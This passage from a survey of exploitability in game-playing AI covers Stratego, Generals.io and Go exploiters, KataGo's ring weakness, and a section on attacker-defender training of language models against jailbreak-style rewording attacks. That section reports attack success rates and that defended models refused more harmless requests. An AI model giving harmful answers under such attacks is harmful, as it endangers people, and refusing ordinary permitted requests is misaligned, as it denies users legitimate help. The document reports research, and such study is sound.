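| Dark Hex | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | 0.72 | 1.00 | — |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

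The MMD figures come from a check that the new code reproduced the results of Sokota and colleagues, who had reported 0.15 and 0.20. The figures are estimates of exploitability, so a true best response might win more. An exploitability of 0.20 means a best response scores 60%, counting draws as half a win. This is far better than PSRO's typical result, which is close to the maximum of 1, but far worse than what exact solvers reach. Policy gradients did best in the comparison but did not come close to equilibrium in these two games.

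PSRO found an exact equilibrium in ordinary Dark Hex with some settings and seeds, probably because the first player there has a strategy that never randomises and wins whatever the second player does. A single learned response can contain that strategy. The first player has no such strategy in the abrupt version. Exploitability rose when Rudolph and colleagues trained each PSRO response for up to 160,000 games instead of 8,000. The total was fixed at 10 million steps, so longer training for each response left room for fewer responses.

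The entropy bonus had a large effect. Coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, but seven widely used software libraries set PPO's default coefficient between 0 and 0.01. A researcher who ran PPO with default settings could easily have concluded that it fails in games with hidden information. The better results with larger coefficients fit the theory, in which the policies cycle if the pull towards the magnet is too weak for the step size.

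Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have proved their hypothesis. Four of the five games are similar, and the ranking still varied between games. They tested one recent method based on CFR and the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, which have dozens of later variants. The specialised methods might have done better with other settings. Longer training might also have helped them, because preliminary tests suggested that every algorithm was still improving after 10 million steps.

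The tuning may also have favoured the policy gradient methods. Their default entropy coefficient, 0.05, came from the earlier MMD paper, which used two of the same games. NFSP's defaults came mostly from an example for Leduc poker, a game thousands of times smaller. Still, the tuning made 50 attempts to find better settings for each method, and the policy gradient methods did much better than PSRO and ESCHER.

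### DeepNash and Ataraxos in *Stratego*

*Stratego* is too large for exploitability to be computed exactly. Each player has 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see until they fight, games can last around 2,000 moves, and the game tree has roughly 10⁵³⁵ positions. DeepNash learned the game in 2022 by self-play with R-NaD, without search or human games, and reached the top three on Gravon, an online *Stratego* platform. Google DeepMind (2022) said that DeepNash's play converges to a Nash equilibrium and is therefore very hard to exploit, and cited the ranking as evidence.

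Neither the convergence proof for R-NaD nor DeepNash's ranking establishes that exploiter agents cannot beat DeepNash. The proof concerns exact updates, not a neural network trained on sampled games. DeepNash earned its ranking by beating most of the people it played, but they were not necessarily studying it for weaknesses.

Ataraxos has a stronger record. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports vastly superhuman play after training that cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier efforts cost millions and fell short of the best humans. The program uses MMD with a single learner, and its updates were large early in training and smaller later to help avoid cycling. It played 163 million games against itself, and it searches ahead during a game using a second network that estimates the opponent's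 hidden pieces, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). Training took a week on 16 graphics processors, plus four days on four more for the second network, and used about 1/34 as many games as DeepNash, according to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026).

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the developers' archive of the series, Ataraxos kept the same strategy throughout. Niemeijer knew this and could look for weaknesses from game to game. Another former world champion considered the fixed strategy a large handicap for the program.

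This is better evidence of robustness than a ladder rank, because a very strong player was trying to exploit a fixed opponent. But a person has little time to find and practise a counter-strategy in 20 games over three weeks, and might never encounter an unusual weakness. Niemeijer's losing score also puts no upper limit on exploitability. Neither the paper's abstract nor the match archive mentions a test with a trained exploiter.

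A convergence theorem for MMD, even one that covered neural networks, would apply only to the trained policy. Ataraxos adds search to that policy when it plays, which could make its play more or less exploitable.

### The Generals.io agent

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) tested whether self-play needs a population of agents. Generals.io is an online strategy game on a grid, in which players expand territory, build armies and try to capture the opponent's general. They see only their own cells and those next to them. The agent trained for seven days on four GPUs, using PPO with an entropy bonus. Its only opponent was its current policy, and its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In early games the generals started close together, because an untrained agent would almost never find the enemy general on a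 full-sized map.

The agent played on the public ladder for two months and finished first in all ten weekly rankings. The table includes extra games against the two strongest humans up to 20 September 2026.

| Opponents | Won | Lost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rated games in the two months | 946 | 201 | 82.5% |
| Humans rated 100 or higher | 110 | 48 | 69.6% |
| Mithraaaa | 189 | 67 | 73.8% |
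| shimatetsu | 32 | 18 | 64.0% |

These results show that superhuman play in this game does not require a league or population. Populations might still help, since Straka and colleagues did not train a league with the same computing power for comparison.

An earlier agent from the same project was easier to beat. Charles University's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* reports that this agent's self-play always converged to an extremely aggressive style. It reached the top 100 but lost to players who could defend and build a lasting advantage. The developers then added rewards for territory and armies, and a pool of three past opponents. The earlier agent also used PPO with an entropy bonus, so regularisation alone did not prevent an exploitable strategy. The new agent had far more computing power and a different network.

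For the new agent, the developers dropped the pool and relied on MMD's convergence properties. Limiting the size of updates does not produce convergence without a pull towards the magnet. The developers leave out this pull when they describe MMD as adding only a pull towards the previous policy to an ordinary policy gradient, and they treat PPO as equivalent in practice because it also limits the size of its updates. The agent's entropy bonus did provide a pull towards a magnet, so the comparison with MMD is reasonable, but the theorem does not cover a neural network in a game with hidden information.

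The deployed agent also uses a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand updates, rather than the last policy from training. Straka and colleagues suggest that the average keeps some ability to handle opponents that the current policy no longer meets. After the first few thousand updates, the averaged network led the current one by 65 Elo points on average, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. The theorems about average policies do not apply, because averaging parameters is different from averaging policies. The gain was also in direct matches, which are weak evidence about exploitability, as the EMAgnet agents in *FootsiesGym* showed.

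Even an equilibrium policy loses some games, so the agent's 201 losses do not prove that it has a weakness. Generals.io is symmetric, so an opponent would have to win more than half of a long series to prove one, and neither of the top two players came close. Mithraaaa played 256 games against the same frozen network, many more than Niemeijer played against Ataraxos, so it is less likely that the agent has a weakness a strong human could easily find.

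Straka and colleagues do not report training an exploiter against the agent. Their training code and simulator are public, and the simulator can run more than 40 million game turns a second on one graphics processor. At the agent's training speed, training an exploiter with 1% of the agent's training budget would take less than two hours on the same four processors.

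## How exploiter agents beat superhuman Go programs

The attack on KataGo grew out of earlier work on simulated robots, which showed that an exploiter can win without learning to play the game well.

### An opponent that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked robots that another team had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps, using exploiters trained with PPO for only 20 million. One victim was the runner in *You Shall Not Pass*, the game of runner and blocker from the PATROL experiments. The blocker that had trained with this runner won 47% of games against it, while the exploiter won 86%. The exploiter lay on the ground in contorted positions throughout, and the runner fell over without any contact.

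To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's input with fixed values.

| Blocker | Wins when the runner sees it | Wins when the runner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training partner | 47% | 78% |
| Exploiter | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against the ordinary blocker, as expected, but went from losing most games against the exploiter to winning 99%. The exploiter had therefore been winning because its posture affected the runner's network, not because it physically blocked the runner.

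In *You Shall Not Pass*, exploiters had to learn the particular postures that made the runner fall, because strange behaviour alone was not enough. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, although they won 30% to 50% in a penalty shoot-out. Random movement made the activity in the victims' networks almost as unusual as the exploiters did.

The attack worked less well in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls loses. The exploiter learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and one victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but two others did better. Four-legged sumo robots were even harder to exploit. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the exploiter had less to manipulate because fewer numbers describe a four-legged opponent's position, though four-legged robots may also be harder to knock over.

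All these robots performed below human level, so the weakness might have disappeared with more skill.

### Training an exploiter against KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested this possibility on KataGo. KataGo's network takes a Go position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, KataGo searches ahead by building a tree of possible continuations. Each "visit" adds one position to the tree, and the network evaluates that position. During self-play training, the network learns to predict the search's choices and the final results of the games. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human when it uses more than 128 visits per move.

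The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters. Their exploiter's network started from random parameters and had only 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate them.

Like ISMCTS-BR, the exploiter searches ahead and uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so a move that would fail against a good player can score well if KataGo usually answers it badly. The prediction leaves out KataGo's own search, because simulating it would multiply the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

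The exploiter faced weaker victims first, as in the staged Go training of Timbers and colleagues. It started against an early version of KataGo without search and moved to a later version whenever it won more than half its games. Once it reached the latest network, the researchers raised KataGo's search in stages to 131,072 visits, each time after the exploiter won 75% of games.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. Wang and colleagues' first exploiter got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules, then ended the game by passing too. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but only 15% when KataGo searched with 8 visits. After the researchers added a rule that kept KataGo from passing too early, this exploiter lost every game.

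They then trained another exploiter against KataGo with the passing rule in place, and it found a more serious weakness. The table gives this exploiter's results against KataGo without the rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Exploiter's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

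At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

Training the exploiter took about 2,220 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor, or 14% of KataGo's estimated minimum of 15,881 days. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's estimate, already won 94% of its games against KataGo with the passing rule and 4,096 visits. The exploiter played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo did, but its later games took a lot of computing because KataGo searched so heavily in them.

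### Beating KataGo and losing to beginners

A Go novice on the research team beat this exploiter twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The exploiter also played over 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server, where its rank settled around 17 kyu, a novice's level. It was at a slight disadvantage against humans, because its search predicted their moves with KataGo's network. Still, the exploiter loses to a novice but beats KataGo, which beats professionals. David Wu, who created KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

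Without further training, the exploiter won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These win rates are low, but a novice would normally have almost no chance against either program, and the exploiter's search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

People can use the exploit too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the exploiter's games and then won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone. Other players have since beaten several more programs in the same way, so the exploit is a general strategy rather than a memorised sequence of moves. Although KataGo had been public since 2019, Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had used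 the strategy before their exploiter found it.

### A ring of stones that looks safe

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid. Stones of the same colour that touch along the grid lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, so a player has to know roughly how many liberties each group has.

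The exploiter places a small group and lets KataGo surround it until KataGo's stones form a ring. The exploiter then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. The ring is so large that losing it decides the game. KataGo could save it with simple moves, but typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In one analysed game, the exploiter began to surround the ring at move 74, and KataGo could still have escaped just before move 189.

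In the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggests that KataGo's network miscounts the liberties of a ring of stones. The network is convolutional, so each layer mostly passes information between neighbouring points. Such a network can easily count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own. This works for a line or a branching shape, but on a ring the total can return to where it started, and the same liberties are then added again.

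Suppose a ring of 12 stones has 3 liberties, and the running total of liberties moves one stone per layer. The total reaches 3 after one lap, 6 after two and 9 after three. A group with 9 liberties usually looks safe, but one with 3 may be close to capture. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so a network that miscounts their liberties loses very little in ordinary training. He was more than 70% confident in the general idea of this explanation.

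Several tests show that the ring shape triggers the error. Wu found that KataGo evaluated these positions correctly once he edited them to break the ring, even if the inner group stayed surrounded. Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing the colour of one stone, which left the best moves and the safety of every group unchanged. Even so, the evaluation changed greatly in many versions of KataGo, and the network's internal activity differed sharply in a few channels of its 26th layer. The exploiter also won only on boards of at least 12×12, the sizes on which it built rings. These tests don't establish that the network literally counts liberties twice.

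### What the losses mean for the theory

Go has no hidden information. The rules used here forbid repeating an earlier position, so every game ends, and a half-point in the scoring prevents draws. One colour must therefore have a strategy that wins every game, though nobody knows which colour on a full-sized board. A policy that no exploiter could beat would win every game with that colour, and so win at least half the games in a match split evenly between colours. At 4,096 visits, KataGo won less than 3% of its games against the exploiter, so its training had not reached such a policy.

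The attack's success does not contradict the convergence theorems, because none of them covers a neural network trained on sampled games of Go. It was already certain that KataGo had weaknesses, since perfect play is infeasible in a game this large. The attack showed that a serious weakness could be found with only a fraction of the compute used to train KataGo, and that a person could learn to exploit it.

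### Why self-play left the weakness in place

A program that stored every position in a table and kept visiting all of them could learn correct estimates, starting from the last moves and working backwards. KataGo had played about 57 million training games, which covered only a tiny fraction of possible Go positions. Its developers later started a few tenths of a percent of training games from positions with rings, and Wu reports that the network's predictions for many such positions changed dramatically within two months. A shortage of these positions in training was therefore at least part of the problem.

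The passing exploit also suggests that KataGo lacked experience with the positions it faced. Just before the end of those games, KataGo's prediction of the final score was typically wrong by more than 220 points, while the exploiter's much smaller network, which had trained on such positions, was wrong by less than 2.

One remedy is to start training games from a wider range of positions. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes an earlier method, Go-Exploit, that starts games from stored positions instead of an empty board, and reports that it produced stronger play in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. These results do not show whether the method makes programs harder to exploit. KataGo's training already included some varied starting positions, and they did not prevent the error with rings.

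Convolutional networks are not the only ones with this weakness. Wu's account suggests that a different kind of network might generalise correctly to rare positions, which would then do no harm. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a vision transformer, in which every point on the board can exchange information with every other point in a single layer. It learned by self-play and reached an estimated top-human level with 32,768 visits per move. An exploiter adapted from the one that beat KataGo still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. This result does not rule out Wu's account, because a transformer could also learn a way of counting that fails on rings.

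*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. In a test based on 24 of the exploiter's games, the attack had a 70% probability of success against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one, so the network's design affects how serious the error is. But the test used existing games, and a new exploiter trained against the mixed network might have succeeded more often.

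Both networks had learned from a million games between strong human players, so the error can arise without self-play. A likely common cause is that human games and self-play games both contain few dangerous rings. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary of the KataGo attack, notes that such positions rarely occur in human games.

Search can fail to correct the network's mistakes because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates the ring as safe at every step before the capture, the search has to reach the capture to detect the danger. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. It found a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000.

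More search therefore helps, but the exploiter learned to set deeper traps. It began to beat KataGo consistently at 4,096 visits only near the end of its training. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with 1,600 visits, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 6.4 moves before it. In wins by a later version against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move in all five.

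Self-play could correct the error if one copy of KataGo attacked the other's ring and won, but both copies use the same network, so the copy that should attack also overestimates the ring's safety and plays elsewhere. The ring survives, and the result seems to confirm the wrong estimate. Tseng and colleagues think self-play probably gets stuck in roughly this way.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) indirectly supports this explanation. The researchers used AlphaZero's method to train agents on games for which a solver can compute the best moves. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. On a 10×11 grid, when a winning move was available, the ordinary agent chose one only 47% of the time, and it missed at least one in each of the 60 test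 games.

Kong and colleagues then trained another agent with the same search budget but used the solver's moves as an extra training target. It made no mistakes in 60 games, so the network could learn the moves needed in those games, though self-play had not taught them. The agent was still wrong in 17% of randomly generated positions. In Connect Four, training on the solver's moves raised agreement with the best moves only from 79% to 85%, and every game still contained a mistake, so a lack of good training examples does not fully explain the errors there. Some of those mistakes may have been harmless, because the solver scores a quick win above a slow one.

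These experiments show that self-play can stop short of perfect play, but they do not show that two copies of KataGo failed to improve because they shared the same error. A more direct test of that explanation would be to train a Go program of similar strength with a method other than ordinary self-play, then train exploiters against it. Tseng and colleagues propose using PSRO or DeepNash's method to discover the ring strategy during training and learn to defend against it.

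## Whether retraining against exploiters makes a policy robust

When an exploiter finds a weakness, developers can train the victim on it. KataGo's developers did this by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng and colleagues tested the retrained KataGo against new exploiters, and also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining and a different kind of network. The retrained networks usually beat the exploiters they had trained against but lost to new ones, which mostly used other kinds of ring.

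### Adding ring positions to self-play

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original exploiter's games. KataGo still played both sides, but these games began with the ring already on the board. The developers added more positions as Go players found other rings.

After KataGo's defensive training, the original exploiter's win rate fell to 0%. By May 2023, however, Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned the exploiter (trained it further) against a defended network, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much defensive training. Their fine-tuned exploiters won up to 92% of games when KataGo searched less, and fewer when it searched more.

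One exploiter found a weakness unrelated to rings. Its training started from a version of the original exploiter saved before that program had discovered rings. KataGo needlessly lets this exploiter capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. The rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and a group of the exploiter's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids. This "gift" exploiter won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which the researchers estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman. It won less often when KataGo searched more.

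In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift exploiter and from a ring exploiter that had won 65% of games at 4,096 visits to the training data. By May, the gift exploiter won none of 200 games and the ring exploiter won 3%. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned another exploiter, which built larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The fine-tuning took 293 days on a V100 graphics processor, about 0.7% of the estimated computation used to train the victim, although training the exploiter it started from had already taken much more than 293 days. The new exploiter's win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped training it.

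### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence alternated between training KataGo and training the exploiter, starting with the undefended 2022 network and the original exploiter. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest exploiter and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. Once its win rate against the exploiter levelled off, the researchers froze KataGo and trained the exploiter further against it.

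KataGo learned each defence quickly. With 256 visits, it soon won more than 95% of games against the latest exploiter, though it rarely reached 100%. Finding each new exploit took much longer. Over the nine rounds, training the exploiters took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days for training KataGo. The compute required limited the number of rounds, and some later exploiters stopped training while still weak.

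The final network beat all the exploiters from earlier rounds, but the ninth exploiter, which trained against it, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Even the 42% win rate is a sign of a serious flaw. A win rate below 50% does not by itself prove a weakness, but this exploiter relies on a crude strategy that should almost never beat a superhuman program.

Training the ninth exploiter took 26% as much compute as training the victim, counting all the earlier exploiters in the sequence. Most of those earlier exploiters also count towards the victim's compute, because KataGo trained against them. The ninth round of attack alone took 1,005 GPU-days, under 4% of the victim's total.

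Tseng and colleagues also trained two exploiters separately, without using any of the networks from the intermediate rounds. One won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim, and the other won 91% after training with 9%. Both built new kinds of ring. But at 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5%, and further training did not help.

This is weak evidence that the final network is safe when it searches more. The original exploiter also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked against deeper search. The ninth exploiter's results show that such strategies also exist against the final network, even though that exploiter never trained against more than 512 visits.

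The defence may also have made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. The original 2022 network won 66% of games against the final defended network when both used 4,096 visits. Training against exploiters may not be the only cause, since the researchers also switched off several of KataGo's usual self-play settings to simplify training.

### Replacing the convolutional network

The third defence was the vision transformer that lost 78% of its games to a fine-tuned exploiter. Even the original exploiter, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11. It had learned only from its own games, so it had not copied the error from a convolutional network. These results suggest that convolution does not cause the weakness, although a much deeper transformer or another design might avoid it.

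Fine-tuning the exploiter for this attack took about 409 GPU-days, while training its victim, the transformer, took only 563. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the cause of the weakness than about how much effort it takes to exploit a transformer.

### What improved and what did not

Tseng and colleagues measure robustness in three ways.

The first standard compares the program with people. A program is human-robust if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over some decisions and consistently get a much better result. An observer who knows the whole game chooses when the person steps in, but the person plays without hindsight. None of the defended networks meets this standard. An amateur can defend against most of the ring attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring before the exploiter captures the ring. People find the different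 rings about equally easy to handle, and a human expert carried out several of the attacks.

The second measure is the least compute needed to train an exploiter to a given win rate, when the exploiter searches no more than the victim. Experiments can only give an upper limit on this, because a better training method might need less. For a win rate of 50%, the compute used to train the victim is always an upper limit, since repeating that training would produce an equal opponent.

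The third measure is how quickly the victim's results improve as it searches more. For comparison, the researchers play the victim against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. If the victim needs a larger increase in search to beat an exploiter than to beat this copy, search is correcting the weakness inefficiently.

The table gives the exploiters' win rates. Each exploiter's training compute includes the compute used to train the earlier exploiter it started from. The original exploiter's figure is 10% of KataGo's training compute, not the 14% Wang and colleagues calculated, because the newer estimate of KataGo's compute is higher.

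| Victim | Exploiter | Exploiter's training cost, as share of victim's | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original | 10% | — | 97% | — |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Fine-tuned original | 13% | — | 47% | — |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | — | — |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 13% | — | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | — | 75% | 56% |
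| After nine rounds | Ninth in the sequence | 26% | — | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | First separate exploiter | 5% | 81% | 4% | — |
| After nine rounds | Second separate exploiter | 9% | 91% | 5% | — |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned original | 467% | — | — | 78% |

Deeper search became more useful after retraining. The undefended network lost 72% of games to the original exploiter even at 10 million visits, whereas the network from the nine rounds lost 42% to its strongest known exploiter at 65,536 visits. Search also worked well against the gift exploiter and the two separate exploiters. But none of the defended networks did well on the third measure against its strongest exploiter.

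Exploiters needed somewhat more compute to train when their victims searched deeply. Against a victim using 512 visits, they could still win most games with 5% to 9% of the compute used to train the victim.

The lower win rates are also only lower bounds on what a better exploiter could achieve. The larger-ring exploiter, which trained against the May 2024 network, won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The exploiter trained against the December network won only 27%, despite almost four times as much fine-tuning. The higher win rate against the May network therefore doesn't show that KataGo became easier to exploit between the two networks.

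### Training against the latest exploiter or a mixture

In the nine-round experiment, KataGo played only the latest exploiter in each round, whereas double oracle and PSRO use an equilibrium mixture of all the exploiters so far. The defence could therefore have failed because KataGo lost its ability to beat the older exploiters and cycled between strategies.

The results do not fit this explanation well. If KataGo had been cycling between strategies, later networks would have started losing to early exploiters again, but with at least 16 visits they typically beat all of them. This was partly accidental, because the window of recent games KataGo trained on turned out to be large enough to include every earlier round. KataGo therefore kept learning from the old exploiters as well as the new one. In effect it trained on a mixture of exploiters, though not one with equilibrium weights.

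The final network lost to exploiters that were not in the population, and weighting the existing exploiters better might not have prepared it for them. Failure after nine rounds is also consistent with the theory, since even double oracle can leave exploitability high until its last rounds, as in Zhang and Sandholm's number game.

The number of rounds needed depends on how well the network generalises. Suppose KataGo misjudges 1,000 kinds of ring, and an exploiter needs only one of them to win. After nine rounds, 991 kinds remain if each round corrects only the kind that the latest exploiter uses, but about two remain if each round corrects half of those left.

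Someone who can beat one ring attack can almost certainly beat them all. In Go Magic's March 2026 interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator explains why generalising is harder for a network. The right judgement depends on the liberties of each group, which liberties the groups share, the size of the enclosed spaces and how many groups are fighting. These factors combine in an enormous number of ways. The usual rules of thumb for judging whether a group is safe can fail when the group forms a ring, and training has to correct these failures across many combinations.

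The exploiters may also have been too weak. Those from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the networks they had trained to beat, but the ninth exploiter later beat those same networks. The earlier exploiters had therefore missed better exploits, and KataGo learned little from the rounds it spent training against them. The timescale-separation theorems assume that the exploiter learns fast enough to stay close to a best response, which these exploiters did not manage even with 18 times as much compute as the defence.

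The evidence favours poor generalisation and weak exploiters over forgetting as explanations, but the experiments do not separate these causes because they never varied one while holding the others fixed. A useful test would be to train two copies of KataGo with the same total computing power, one against the latest exploiter and the other against an equilibrium mixture of opponents, then attack both with new exploiters. Researchers could measure generalisation directly by training networks on increasing numbers of ring types and counting their errors on types left out of training. If those errors fell only slowly, a better mixture of opponents would not be enough to make the policy robust.

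Tseng and colleagues suggest finding new exploits more efficiently, so that a network can train against many more. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning during an attack instead of freezing its policy. The exploiter's success would then depend on how quickly the victim adapts as well as on how good its initial policy is.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because some combinations will still defeat the network no matter how many examples the developers add.

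The May 2024 victim was the last and strongest network of its design, but KataGo's training site has since listed larger and stronger ones, including one from April 2026. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that the project has also released transformer-based networks. These may handle rings better, as the mixed network of Ju and colleagues did on recorded games. Researchers do not appear to have published any test of a new exploiter trained against these newer networks, so nobody knows how exploitable they are.

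Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, as 강 reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). Shin started with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In the second game, Shin planned to protect this lead. The match measured how large a head start a top professional needs. It does not settle whether retraining makes a policy robust, because it did not test whether a weak player with the right exploit can win an even game.

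### Attackers and defenders in language models

Similar training can make language models harder to misuse. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026, first released in December 2025), Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues trained an attacker model and a defender model at the same time. The attacker rewords requests, and the defender has to answer harmless requests and steer harmful ones towards safe information.

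Paulus and colleagues deliberately made the game non-zero-sum, because in a zero-sum version the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish. They instead reward the attacker when the defender answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The game also penalises both models for moving away from their starting policies, as in regularised self-play. They show that the game has a unique equilibrium for tabular policies, but they do not prove that training neural networks reaches it. Because the game is not zero-sum, even an exact equilibrium would lack the worst-case guarantee that an equilibrium has in Go or poker.

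They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The table shows how often attacks produced a harmful answer on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The first row uses a fixed set of attacks prepared on other models. The other rows use established automated methods that adapt to the model under test.

| Attack | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
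| Fixed set | 31.6% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| Fresh, first method | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| Fresh, second method | 48.8% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 12.8% |
| Fresh, third method | 61.6% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 24.4% |

Training reduced the success of every attack, including the fresh ones. But the fresh attacks still succeeded more often than those in the fixed set, so testing on the fixed set alone would have made the models look safer than they were. The third method, which produces a kind of attack the training did not aim to cover, succeeded about a quarter of the time even after training.

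The gains came only partly from training against an attacker that kept improving. In a comparison using Qwen, a defender trained against an attacker that did not learn to attack better had a 5.1% failure rate on the fixed HarmBench set, almost the same as the 4.7% with a learning attacker. The learning attacker made more difference on two other sets of attacks, reducing the failure rate from 16.6% to 8.5% and from 15.0% to 10.3%.

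The models also answered fewer harmless requests after the training. On a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the share that Llama answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, and Qwen's fell from 100% to 94.4%.

Paulus and colleagues also report that their own trained attacker succeeded 11.3% of the time against the final Qwen defender and 9.7% against the Llama defender. Each defender had trained against this attacker, so these figures resemble KataGo's results against exploiters from earlier rounds. The researchers do not report freezing the finished defender and training a new attacker against it, the test that the Go defences failed.

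## Games with more than two players

Paulus and colleagues' game was not zero-sum, but even zero-sum payoffs are not enough to give an equilibrium its worst-case guarantee in games with three or more players. In such games, an equilibrium policy is safe only while the other players keep to the same equilibrium, and several players may act together to exploit the policy.

### Three coins

Three players each choose heads or tails. If one player differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them. If all three agree, nobody pays.

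Suppose two players each toss a fair coin. A third player who chooses heads earns 0 if both coins land heads (probability ¼), loses 2 if both land tails (probability ¼), and earns 1 if they differ (probability ½). The expected payoff is −½ + ½ = 0, and choosing tails gives the same result. No player can gain by deviating alone, so three independent fair coin tosses are a Nash equilibrium in which each player's expected payoff is 0.

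If two players always match each other, a third player who tosses a fair coin differs from them half the time and pays 2 each time, losing an average of 1 per game. The equilibrium does not protect the third player because its definition covers only deviations by one player at a time.

| The other two players | Fair coin earns | Always heads earns | Best reply earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss separate fair coins | 0 | 0 | 0 |
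| Both always choose heads | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both always choose tails | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Both copy one hidden fair coin | −1 | −1 | −1 |

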